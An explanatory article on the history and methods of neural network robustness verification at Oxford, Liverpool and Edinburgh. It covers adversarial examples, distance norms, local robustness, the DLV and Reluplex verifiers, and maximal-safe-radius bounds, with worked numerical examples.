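# Neural network robustness verification at Oxford, Liverpool and Edinburgh since 2017

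## Adversarial examples, local robustness and the three research groups

Researchers in neural network robustness verification try to prove mathematically that a neural network will keep its decision when its input changes slightly. The field grew out of formal verification, the practice of proving that software or hardware meets a written requirement. Three British centres have worked on it since about 2017: the University of Oxford, the University of Liverpool, and Edinburgh, where Heriot-Watt University and the University of Edinburgh share the work. Most of their early results concern programs that label images.

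### Networks and classifiers

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers (for a grey image, the brightness of each pixel) and returns another list. Each layer of the network forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and passes the results through a fixed non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write a whole layer as Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ₋₁ holds the previous layer's values, Wᵢ the weights and Bᵢ the biases. The weights and biases are learned from data rather than written by hand, which is a large part of why nobody can tell what a network will do by reading them.

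A classifier is a network with one output per label, and its decision is the label with the highest output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use an example small enough to work on paper, with two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ are both 1, z₃ is 4 and z₄ is 1. The outputs are then 4 and −9, and the network assigns label 1.

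### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the network gives it a different one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used optimisation to look for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Networks with a different design or different training data also mislabelled many of these images.

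Szegedy and colleagues compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" around an image, which random sampling rarely finds.

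Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that such pockets exist because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit takes a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, increases the sum by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the increase is 7.84, whereas changing one typical pixel shifts the sum by 0.01. Random noise mostly cancels out, since about half the changes push the sum the wrong way. This is simple algebra for a purely linear model, but it was a hypothesis for deep networks. The evidence was that an attack based on it, which needed little computation, worked very well, driving a simple digit classifier to 99.9% error at ε = 0.25.

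In *Are we safe in self-driving cars?*, Kwiatkowska describes a network that had won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard photographs. Changing a single pixel made it classify a red light as green, in one case with 95% confidence. Kwiatkowska and Zhang concede that this case is arguably artificial, but they also cite a physical attack in which somebody had altered the digit 3 on a real road sign.

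### Measuring the size of a change

"Slightly" needs a number, and researchers in this field use four. Take an image of three pixels and change them by 0.3, 0 and −0.4. The L0 distance counts the pixels that moved, which gives 2. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes and gives 0.7. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.5. L∞ is the largest single change, 0.4. (Mathematicians would object that L0 is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)

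| Change to the three pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

The single bright pixel is the smallest of these changes under L0 and the largest under the other three measures, so which attacks count as small depends on the norm. The traffic-light attack has an L0 distance of 1. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred L∞ because digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every pixel changes by less than the camera can record.

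Distances measured in different norms also differ more as images get larger. If each of 784 pixels changes by 0.1, the L∞ distance is 0.1, the L2 distance is 2.8 and the L1 distance is 78.4, so a reader can learn very little from a robustness result that gives ε without the norm.

### Local robustness

Local robustness is the property that a network gives the same label to every input within a stated region around one given input. That region, the perturbation region, is often the set of all points within distance ε. In symbols, a network f is locally robust at an input x with correct label y if

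for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = y,

where argmax picks out the label with the highest output. One bad x′ anywhere in the region is enough to break the property.

Simple arithmetic can prove that the small network above is robust around the input (1, 0). If each coordinate can move by up to 0.1 (an L∞ region), then x₁ is at least 0.9 and x₂ is at least −0.1, so z₁ is at least 0.8. Since z₂ cannot be negative, z₃ is also at least 0.8. Therefore y₁ is at least 0.8 and y₂ is at most −1.6, so the network assigns label 1 to all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

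Because of the ReLUs, y₁ is never below 0 and y₂ is never above 0, so this network never scores label 2 above label 1. It is about as robust as a network can be, but useless as a classifier. Local robustness is about whether the decision stays the same around one point, and accuracy needs separate evidence. The definition above does require the correct label at x, but in the talk *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, Kwiatkowska (2025) gave a common variant that compares x′ only with the network's own label for x. Under that variant, a network can count as robust at x even if it misclassifies x.

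Researchers settle for checking that a classifier's output stays constant because correct behaviour is so hard to specify. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), the paper that started the Oxford work, points out that an image classifier has no formal specification in the usual sense. Ideally it should agree with human perception, but nobody has a formula for that. The paper therefore assumes that the user can supply a region in which every image has the same true label.

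That assumption can fail badly. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the L∞ radius is 0.5, a uniform mid-grey image is within that radius of every possible image. No classifier could then label a 3 and a 7 correctly and be robust at both, because it would have to give the grey image both labels.

### Testing, verifiers and solvers

A region contains too many points to check by testing each one. Dijkstra (1970) explained in *Notes on Structured Programming* that exhaustive testing is impractical even for a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. On his university's computer, trying all 2⁵⁴ multiplications at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testing, he wrote, can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

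Images are far harder to check exhaustively. For a greyscale image of 784 pixels, none fully black or fully white, letting each pixel stay the same or move one brightness level up or down gives 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or roughly 10³⁷⁴. Testing a million of them at random would reveal little about the rest, and random samples tend to miss the pockets of adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues described.

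Dijkstra's remedy was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. A verifier does this for a neural network. It is a program that tries to prove that the network has a stated property, or to find an input that violates it. If it proves that the property holds for a given network and region, that result is called a certificate. Researchers have used SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers for this. An SMT solver takes a logical formula over, say, linear inequalities between real numbers, and either finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. To check local robustness, the user encodes the network together with the *opposite* of the wanted property, which is that some x′ within ε of x gets a different label. The solver then either shows that no such x′ exists, which means the network is robust in that region, or finds one, which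 is an adversarial example.

Verification is hard because each ReLU either passes its value on or returns 0, so a naive encoding of n ReLUs can split into 2ⁿ sub-problems. Katz and colleagues, then at Stanford, worked on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, which would mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so any method is likely to be very slow in the worst case. Their solver could often ignore many of the ReLUs in these networks, and it proved several of the networks' properties.

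A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether a property holds. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They overestimate the range of outputs that a network can produce, so their proofs are valid, but they may fail to prove a true property because of the overestimate.

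Definitions of soundness and completeness vary between authors, which can confuse readers comparing claims. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, counts a false report of a violation as a failure of completeness and treats termination in finite time as a third requirement. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier to produce genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs, and includes termination in finite time in its definition of completeness.

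### Oxford, Liverpool and Edinburgh

The central figure at Oxford is Marta Kwiatkowska, who was already known for her work on model checking, the automatic checking of systems against logical requirements. Her neural network work began under Mobile Autonomy, a robotics programme that started in 2015 with money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. The Engineer's *UK research aims for pervasive mobile robotics* reported that the grant was £5m. According to the University of Oxford's *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant* page, Paul Newman of the engineering department led the programme and Kwiatkowska was a co-investigator.

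*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* came out of that programme. Xiaowei Huang, Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu, all at Oxford at the time, posted the paper in 2016, and Kwiatkowska presented it in a keynote at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2017. The paper's entry in REF 2021, part of Britain's periodic assessment of university research, credits it with having "initiated the study" of the problem for modern networks. That is generous, given that the Stanford group's solver appeared at the same conference.

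Kwiatkowska's next large grant was FUN2MODEL, a five-year European Research Council project worth £2.4m, which began on 1 October 2019 according to the University of Oxford. Three of the six research themes listed in CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning* concern topics other than robustness, such as causal inference and games between several agents. She remains a professor at Oxford and also holds a part-time chair at the Polish Academy of Sciences, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS* page.

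A separate Oxford group, in engineering, formed around M. Pawan Kumar and Philip Torr. Rudy Bunel and colleagues there developed branch and bound, which splits a verification problem into cases and bounds the outputs in each until every case is settled. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) cites their 2020 paper for this method.

Huang left Oxford for Liverpool, where he founded the Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Laboratory and is now a professor. He writes on his University of Liverpool page that exact verification is the gold standard but does not scale to production networks, and that his group therefore moved towards statistical guarantees. He now coordinates RobustifAI, a €9.3m European project on generative AI that runs until 2028.

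The Edinburgh work started later and from a different direction, that of programming languages. Ekaterina Komendantskaya opened the Lab for AI and Verification at Heriot-Watt in March 2019, at first as a place for robotics students to meet logicians, and by May it had 12 members. That month Komendantskaya (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses*, showed how clumsy the existing tools were by trying to verify a single artificial neuron in three of them:

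- **Z3**, an SMT solver that she drove from the programming language Python, could not reach the neuron's definition directly. She had to step through a finite set of inputs and prove by hand that the steps covered the region.
- **Coq**, an interactive theorem prover (software in which a person builds a proof that the machine checks step by step), handled general theorems well. Asked to compute the neuron's output for one input, it returned a long unevaluated expression.
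- **F\***, a language that passes proof tasks to Z3, did best. It proved that the neuron outputs 1 whenever both inputs are at least 0.5.

The F\* proof is easy to check by hand. The weights are 0.194 and 0.195, so the weighted sum is at least 0.1945, which is above the threshold of 0.184. But F\* had trouble with a simpler-looking statement about one specific input. Dissatisfaction with such problems later led the group to develop Vehicle, a language for stating what a network must do.

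Komendantskaya, who now holds chairs at Heriot-Watt and Southampton, also led AISEC ("AI Secure and Explainable by Construction"), an EPSRC project whose investigators included David Aspinall of the University of Edinburgh. Her University of Southampton profile gives the project's value as £3m, while a page at Imperial College London gives £800,000 for one grant number, probably a single university's share. Two of the project's younger researchers, Luca Arnaboldi and Marco Casadio, are listed as members of the Zeroth Research team in *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, a Manifund funding appeal for work on verification software.

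## Safety of a single image classification: the 2017 Oxford method

Huang and colleagues wanted to determine whether any small change to a given image would alter the label a trained network assigns to it. Their program, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), relies on the SMT solver Z3. In an early version of their paper they called it the first SMT-based framework for verifying multi-layer networks, and in the final version they changed "first" to "novel". The new wording is fairer, because Pulina and Tacchella had verified a neural network with a constraint solver in 2010. Katz and colleagues describe that earlier method as replacing the network's smooth activation functions with straight-line pieces and refining the pieces whenever the solver produced a false counterexample. According to the Oxford group, the method worked only with six neurons.

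DLV ran on a network with 138 million weights, but only because its designers left out most of the checks that a full proof would need.

### General safety

Huang and colleagues call the numbers that an image produces at one layer of a network its activation at that layer, and they treat the image itself as the activation at layer 0. Around the activation of an image x at layer k they choose a region of nearby activations, written ηₖ. Their definition of general safety is then:

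a network N is safe for input x and region ηₖ if every activation in ηₖ leads to the same final label as x.

At layer 0, this is the variant of local robustness that uses the network's own label for x as the standard. At higher layers, the region consists of activations inside the network. The group looked there because of a common view that each layer of a deep network turns the image into a form where the classes are easier to separate.

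The group assumes that everything in the region shares one true label, as a human observer would judge it. This makes sense for images but is much harder to interpret inside the network. The first hidden layer of their digit classifier holds 21,632 numbers, and nobody can look at those and judge whether they still depict a 7. DLV partly avoids the problem by translating what it finds in a hidden layer back into an image people can inspect.

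### Manipulations and ladders

A region usually contains infinitely many points, so DLV replaces it with a finite set of them. It moves from point to point by manipulations, which are rules for changing some or all of the numbers in an activation. Manipulations are meant to model changes such as a scratch, a bad camera angle or different weather. The start and end of a manipulation are opposite corners of a box, and DLV draws conclusions about the whole box from those two corners.

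The manipulations available at a point are *valid* if their boxes together surround the point. In a plane, four diagonal moves, one into each quadrant, are enough. Two moves that both go up and to the right would not be valid, because they leave the other directions unexamined.

A ladder is a sequence of points that starts at x. Each later point comes from applying a manipulation to the one before, and the sequence ends when the next step would leave the region. Suppose x is (0, 0), the region is the square where both coordinates run from −2 to 2, and a manipulation can change each coordinate by 1. Then (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) is a ladder, because the next step in that direction would be (3, 3), which is outside the square.

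Several moves are possible at each point, so the ladders form a tree. Huang and colleagues require the tree to be complete, meaning that it includes every valid manipulation at every point, and covering, meaning that the boxes together contain the whole region. A network is *safe with respect to manipulations* if the label never changes along any ladder in such a tree. DLV tries to check this property.

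### Why the steps must be minimal

Theorem 1 of the paper states that general safety implies safety with respect to any set of manipulations. This follows almost immediately, because every point on a ladder lies in the region. The theorem is useful for showing that a region is not safe, since one point on a ladder with a different label is enough.

The converse is not always true. For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and gives label B between 0.4 and 0.6 and label A everywhere else. Let x be 0, let the region run from −1 to 1, and let each manipulation move by 1. The ladders contain only −1, 0 and 1, which all have label A, so the classifier is safe with respect to these manipulations. It is not safe in the general sense, because 0.5 is in the region and has label B.

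Theorem 2 rules out such cases by assuming that the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be split into two finer ones that meet at a point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. The step from 0 to 1 is not minimal, because it can be split this way at 0.5. The step from 0 to 0.5 is minimal even though its ends have different labels, because checking the ends is enough to find the change. If all the manipulations are minimal, safety with respect to them implies general safety.

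Proving that a step is minimal requires proving that its box contains no pocket, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Cutting the steps to 0.25 would find the pocket in this example, but it would miss a pocket between 0.3 and 0.4. Huang and colleagues accept that computing minimal manipulations is not practical.

They reply that digital images are discrete. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a search in steps of one brightness level cannot miss any values in between. This is correct for the input layer, but they acknowledge that such a search is infeasible, because changing each pixel by at most one level already gives a small digit image about 10³⁷⁴ variants. The argument is weaker in the hidden layers, where activations are not whole numbers and a step of size 1 has no special meaning.

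### Refinement from layer to layer

DLV tries to make its steps finer by moving deeper into the network. Starting at a chosen layer, it repeats the following procedure:

1. It picks a region at the current layer that is large enough to cover the previous layer's region when mapped back.
2. It picks manipulations fine enough that a sequence of them can reproduce any single manipulation at the previous layer.
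3. It searches the ladders for a change of label.
4. If it finds none, it reports the network safe for this region and these manipulations, and goes on to the next layer.
5. If it finds one, it works backwards through the layers to look for an input that would cause it.

According to Theorem 3, safety at one layer implies safety at the previous layer if the manipulations satisfy the condition in step 2. In theory, a safety result at a deeper layer is therefore at least as strong as one at an earlier layer.

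Step 5 is necessary because some activations do not correspond to any input. For example, if a hidden layer has two units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), they can never both be positive. The activation (1, 1) is therefore impossible, and a label change found there would not be a label change for any real input. For ReLU layers, DLV uses Z3 to search for an earlier activation that leads to the one where the label changed, and it discards the point if there is none. If many inputs lead to the same activation, they all have the same label, so any of them will do.

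Huang and colleagues demonstrate refinement on a small network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, which classifies points in the plane as above or below a curve. They trained it on 5,000 points, and its accuracy is above 99%. They then let each coordinate of the input (3.59, 1.11) vary by up to 1, in steps of 1. DLV therefore examined nine points, with a first coordinate of 2.59, 3.59 or 4.59 and a second of 0.11, 1.11 or 2.11. All nine had the same label, so the network was safe with respect to these manipulations at layer 0.

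At the first hidden layer, DLV selected two of the 20 neurons, numbers 17 and 19, and let them vary by 3.6 and 3.52 in either direction. When it mapped the new points back to the plane, one of them had the other label, so the square contained a class change that the nine points had missed. DLV's report of "safe" at layer 0 was correct by the definition, but it would have misled anyone who read it as a statement about the whole square. Refinement found the class change in this example, but if the hidden layer's steps had also been too coarse, nothing in the output would have revealed it.

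### Shortcuts for large networks

Exhaustive search is feasible with two neurons, but for an image network DLV needs several shortcuts, each of which narrows what a "safe" verdict covers.

The method varies only some of the numbers in a layer. At the first layer it examines, it selects a limited number of dimensions (neurons), choosing those whose activations are furthest from the layer's average. The idea is that extreme activations carry the most explicit information about the image, so changing them is most likely to change the label. Choosing dimensions by their derivatives worked less well in the paper's experiments.

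Even the selected dimensions allow too many combinations to search. If each of 150 numbers can go down by 1, stay the same or go up by 1, there are 3¹⁵⁰ combinations, about 4 × 10⁷¹. DLV therefore groups the dimensions into "features" and treats the features as independent, so that it can search them one by one. With 15 features of ten dimensions each, this leaves 15 × 3¹⁰ combinations, or fewer than 900,000.

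Independence fails, for example, when the correct label's lead over its rival is 0.5 − ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are both 0 for the original image and can each rise to 1. Raising either one alone leaves the lead at 0.5, but raising both to 1 lowers it to −0.5 and changes the label. A search that varied a and b separately would miss this change.

DLV can process the features in one fixed order (single-path search) or try all possible orders (multi-path search). The experiments on the largest networks used single-path search, which is faster.

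The last shortcut loosens the condition for refinement. In the theory, a sequence of steps at the deeper layer must end exactly at the point that the earlier layer's manipulation reaches. Steps of fixed length will rarely do that, so DLV accepts a sequence that ends within a chosen precision ε of that point. Theorem 3 assumes an exact match, so it does not directly cover this weaker condition.

### The experiments

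The group ran all its experiments on a MacBook Pro with 8 GB of memory. The networks were good for their time, but the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The first image network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, with over 99% accuracy. Huang and colleagues let DLV change at most 150 of the 21,632 dimensions in the first hidden layer. For most images it found a way to change the label using at most 100 dimensions, and for some at most 30. When they limited it to 40 dimensions on certain images, it searched all the layers, found no change of label, and reported that the network was safe. Finding an adversarial example took up to several minutes.

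For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the researchers used a network with 1.25 million weights and allowed changes in 500 dimensions. DLV took between a few seconds and 20 minutes per image. The changes were visible, but a person would still have recognised the object.

VGG16, the 138-million-weight network, sorts larger photographs into 1,000 classes. Here DLV worked on the second layer, which has 3,211,264 dimensions. By changing 6,346 of them, it got one street sign classified as a "bird house". For another sign, it found no adversarial example within 20,000 dimensions, about 0.6% of the layer, and reported the network safe. A change to the photograph itself would also be hard to confine to those dimensions, because each colour value of a pixel feeds into up to 576 numbers in this layer (nine positions for each of 64 filters). It is therefore unclear how many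 photographs besides the original this result covers.

The fourth image dataset consisted of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and this time the group used multi-path search. DLV took about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with 79% confidence. The paper gives this limit in miles, although German signs use kilometres. DLV took only seconds to alter a speed limit of 80 so that the network classified it as a 30, with 99% confidence.

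Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two established attacks on 500 random MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts every pixel by ε. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) uses derivatives to choose a small set of pixels to change so as to push the image towards a particular wrong label.

| Method and setting | Images misclassified | Average L2 distance | Average L1 distance |
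|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, 75 dimensions | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, 150 dimensions | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, 450 dimensions | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The distances cover only the images on which each method succeeded. They appear to be averages per pixel, which fits the FGSM rows well. They cannot be ordinary L1 and L2 distances, because some L1 values are smaller than the corresponding L2 values, which is impossible for the same change.

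JSMA, which comes with no guarantee, did best on both counts. With 150 dimensions, DLV failed on about 105 of the 500 images, while JSMA at its better setting failed on about five. At least 100 images therefore had an adversarial example that DLV missed. DLV was using single-path search in a limited region, so these misses are consistent with the theory, but they show that a failed search was weak evidence that an image had no adversarial examples.

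DLV did better than JSMA in a separate test on one image of a 7. Both methods altered the image so that the network classified it as a 3, but DLV made a smaller change, with an L2 distance of 0.14 compared with 0.17 for JSMA. For this test, DLV used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many different paths. The group later developed this idea into a game-based search.

### Goodfellow and Papernot's objection

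Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) discussed the Oxford paper in their blog post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, published in June, a month before the paper appeared at its conference. They quoted Dijkstra's remark about bugs and added that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failure, whereas a security guarantee needs an upper bound.

They credited DLV with scaling to much larger networks than the 2010 method, but argued that DLV's assumptions, such as that only some hidden units matter for a given input, rule out an absolute guarantee. An attacker who manipulates a unit that DLV ignored could produce an adversarial example that DLV would never find. In the VGG16 case, DLV ignored more than 3.19 million units.

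The Oxford paper does state that its guarantee is conditional. According to the abstract, the guarantee holds "for the given region and set of manipulations", and the introduction adds that it assumes minimality. But a reader who knows only that DLV "guarantees" to find misclassifications would be misled, and a conditional guarantee is of little use if nobody can check the condition. The two sides were on good terms. The Oxford paper thanks Goodfellow and Papernot for discussions, and the blog post thanks Kwiatkowska for spotting an error in a figure.

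Later work gave a more substantial reply. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), with Huang as lead author, cites it as showing that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee minimal manipulations. A Lipschitz constant is a number K such that the output changes by at most K times the change in the input. Suppose the correct label's score is 3 higher than any other at some grid point, and this lead can change by at most 10 times the distance moved. Then the label cannot change within a distance of 0.3. If the grid is fine enough for such neighbourhoods to cover the whole region, no misclassified point can lie between grid points.

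A Lipschitz constant for the selected units addresses the concern about gaps between the points, but not Goodfellow and Papernot's objection, because it gives no information about what happens when the other units change. A verifier could include every unit, but the grid would then be impossibly large. Their objection therefore still applies to DLV as it was used in 2017.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a paper by other researchers, similarly describes the original DLV as sound only if its search tree is minimal. The paper's own simplified version reports a property as proved only after showing that an overestimate of the network's possible outputs stays within the allowed set. A search that finds no counterexample is not enough, so this version is sound but incomplete.

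Goodfellow and Papernot raised two further problems with every method of this kind. Nobody can list all the inputs around which a classifier ought to be stable, since new natural inputs keep arriving. The regions are also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers use small distances because people agree that the label should not change within them, but the true region for a label is presumably larger and much less regular.

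### Reluplex

Reluplex, the Stanford solver by Katz and colleagues, avoids DLV's gaps by encoding the whole network exactly. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time. It splits the problem into a ReLU's two cases only after five failed repairs of that ReLU.

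A small example from the paper shows why this saves work. A network has one input x, two hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output y that is their sum. The task is to determine whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. Since y is too small, it raises y to 0.5, and to keep the sum correct it also raises the output of the first ReLU to 0.5. That output no longer matches the ReLU's input, which is still 0, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 as well, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second ReLU then has an input of −0.5 and correctly outputs 0, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting into cases.

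Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype collision avoidance networks for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had designed the networks to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB with less than 3 MB of weights. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Because the inputs have a physical meaning, the researchers could check more than whether a label stays constant. For example, they proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table.

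Reluplex took a total of 394,517 seconds of computing, or about four and a half days, to prove one property on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on four others. Huang and colleagues noted that their MNIST network had 630,016 ReLUs, against 300 in each of these networks, and doubted that a full encoding could scale that far. They also had good reason not to give a whole network to Z3, the general-purpose solver inside DLV. When Katz and colleagues gave Z3 eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks, it solved none of them within four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, most of them in under ten seconds.

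Katz and colleagues criticised DLV's use of discrete points. A "safe" verdict from DLV depends on the assumption that a finite set of points correctly represents an infinite region, whereas Reluplex can rule out irregularities between the points. Huang and colleagues answered that the benefits of handling continuous spaces were "not yet clear". Their own example around (3.59, 1.11) suggests that there are benefits. So does the fact that JSMA found adversarial examples for images where DLV had found none, although DLV's restriction to a few dimensions may have mattered more in that comparison than the gaps between its points.

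Besides its limited speed, Reluplex handles only ReLUs and similar piecewise linear functions, while DLV can also handle smooth activation functions. Although its encoding is exact, Reluplex computes with rounded floating-point numbers, so its developers concede that they cannot guarantee soundness. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* mentions another group that found several wrong results from Reluplex and suspected that rounding caused them. Later exact methods still followed Reluplex in reasoning about the whole network, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for convolutional networks that builds on it.

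Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to check local robustness at five inputs of one ACAS Xu network, with L∞ distances from 0.01 to 0.1. At one input, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved there was none within 0.025. At another, it proved robustness at every distance tested, taking 6 seconds for 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. A user can repeat such queries at distances in between to narrow down how far an input can change before the network's decision changes.

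## The maximal safe radius: how far an image can change before its label does

The maximal safe radius of an input is the largest distance within which no change alters the network's label. A local robustness check gives a yes or no for one distance ε that the user has fixed in advance. Knowing the radius settles the check for every ε, because the answer is yes below the radius and no above it. For example, Reluplex's two results at one ACAS Xu input show that the radius there is between 0.025 and 0.05.

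Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example in a region of size d around the input α:

MSR(α) = min { ‖α − α′‖ : ‖α − α′‖ ≤ d and N(α′) ≠ N(α) },

where N(α) is the network's label for α. If the region contains no adversarial example, they set the radius slightly above d, because all they know is that it is larger than d. They also use a targeted version, which counts only changes to one chosen wrong label. The ordinary radius is the smallest of the targeted ones.

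### Upper and lower bounds

An attack can only give an upper bound on the radius. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 3, the radius is at most 3, but the attack may have missed a closer one. If it finds nothing, the radius could still be tiny. A proof gives a lower bound. For example, proving that no image within distance 1 has a different label shows that the radius is at least 1.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang report both bounds for a "keep right" traffic sign. They describe the sign as certified safe for changes of up to 1.463 in L2 distance, while the best attack needed a change of about 3. The radius lies between these figures, but its exact value is unknown. On a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels, a distance of 1.463 is enough to switch two of the 6,912 colour values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over all the values, it changes each by only about 4.5 brightness levels out of 255.

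### How a Lipschitz constant turns a few evaluations into a proof

The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The network labels the image correctly as long as the margin is positive. A Lipschitz constant K limits how fast the margin can drop between the points that a program has checked.

Suppose an image changes along a straight segment of length 1. The margin is 1.0 at one end and 0.6 at the other, and K = 2. At distance x from the first end, the margin is at least 1.0 − 2x. Measured from the other end, it is at least 0.6 − 2(1 − x). The two lines cross at x = 0.6, where both equal −0.2. In general, the lowest value that the margin w could take between two neighbouring points a and b is

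(w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2,

which here is (1.0 + 0.6)/2 − 1 = −0.2. This settles nothing, because the margin *could* be negative but need not be.

If a third evaluation, at the midpoint, gives a margin of 0.7, the lower bound is (1.0 + 0.7)/2 − 0.5 = 0.35 for the left half and (0.7 + 0.6)/2 − 0.5 = 0.15 for the right half. Both bounds are positive, so three evaluations are enough to prove that every image on the segment keeps its label.

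With K = 20, the same three evaluations would give −4.15 and −4.35. Even if the margin were 0.6 at every point tested, the points would have to be less than 0.06 apart. Constants that are easy to prove tend to be large. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K for the whole network, but ten layers with a constant of 3 each give K = 59,049.

For whole images, Wu and colleagues use a grid on which each of the n colour values moves in steps of τ. In L2 distance, a grid cell has a diameter of √n × τ, and every image is within half a diameter of a grid point. The label cannot change within that distance of a grid point if

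cell diameter ≤ 2 × margin / (K₁ + K₂),

where K₁ and K₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the two competing scores. If this holds at every grid point and the nearest adversarial grid point is at distance D, the true radius is between D minus half a diameter and D. For a digit with 784 pixels, half a diameter is 14τ, so steps of 0.01 leave an uncertainty of 0.14. Grid points next to a label boundary have margins close to 0, however, so the condition tends to fail near an adversarial example. The proof then covers only the part of the region where the condition holds.

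### Feature-guided black-box testing

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for small adversarial changes without access to a network's weights. Their tool, SafeCV, works as follows:

1. It runs SIFT (Scale Invariant Feature Transform), an established computer vision algorithm, to find keypoints. These are spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings, each with a position, a size and a strength.
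2. It converts the keypoints into a probability distribution over pixels, which favours pixels near strong keypoints.
3. One player picks a keypoint. A second player picks a pixel by sampling from this distribution and sets it to its lowest or highest value.
4. The players continue until the label changes or the image leaves the allowed region.
5. Monte Carlo tree search repeats the game many times, concentrating on moves that have led to nearby adversarial examples.

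Wicker and colleagues use SIFT as a rough stand-in for human perception. Given a minute per image, their tool SafeCV changed the label of MNIST digits by altering 14.1 values on average. An optimised version of JSMA needed 17 to 20, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner needed 8.5. Unlike SafeCV, both of these attacks have access to the network's internals.

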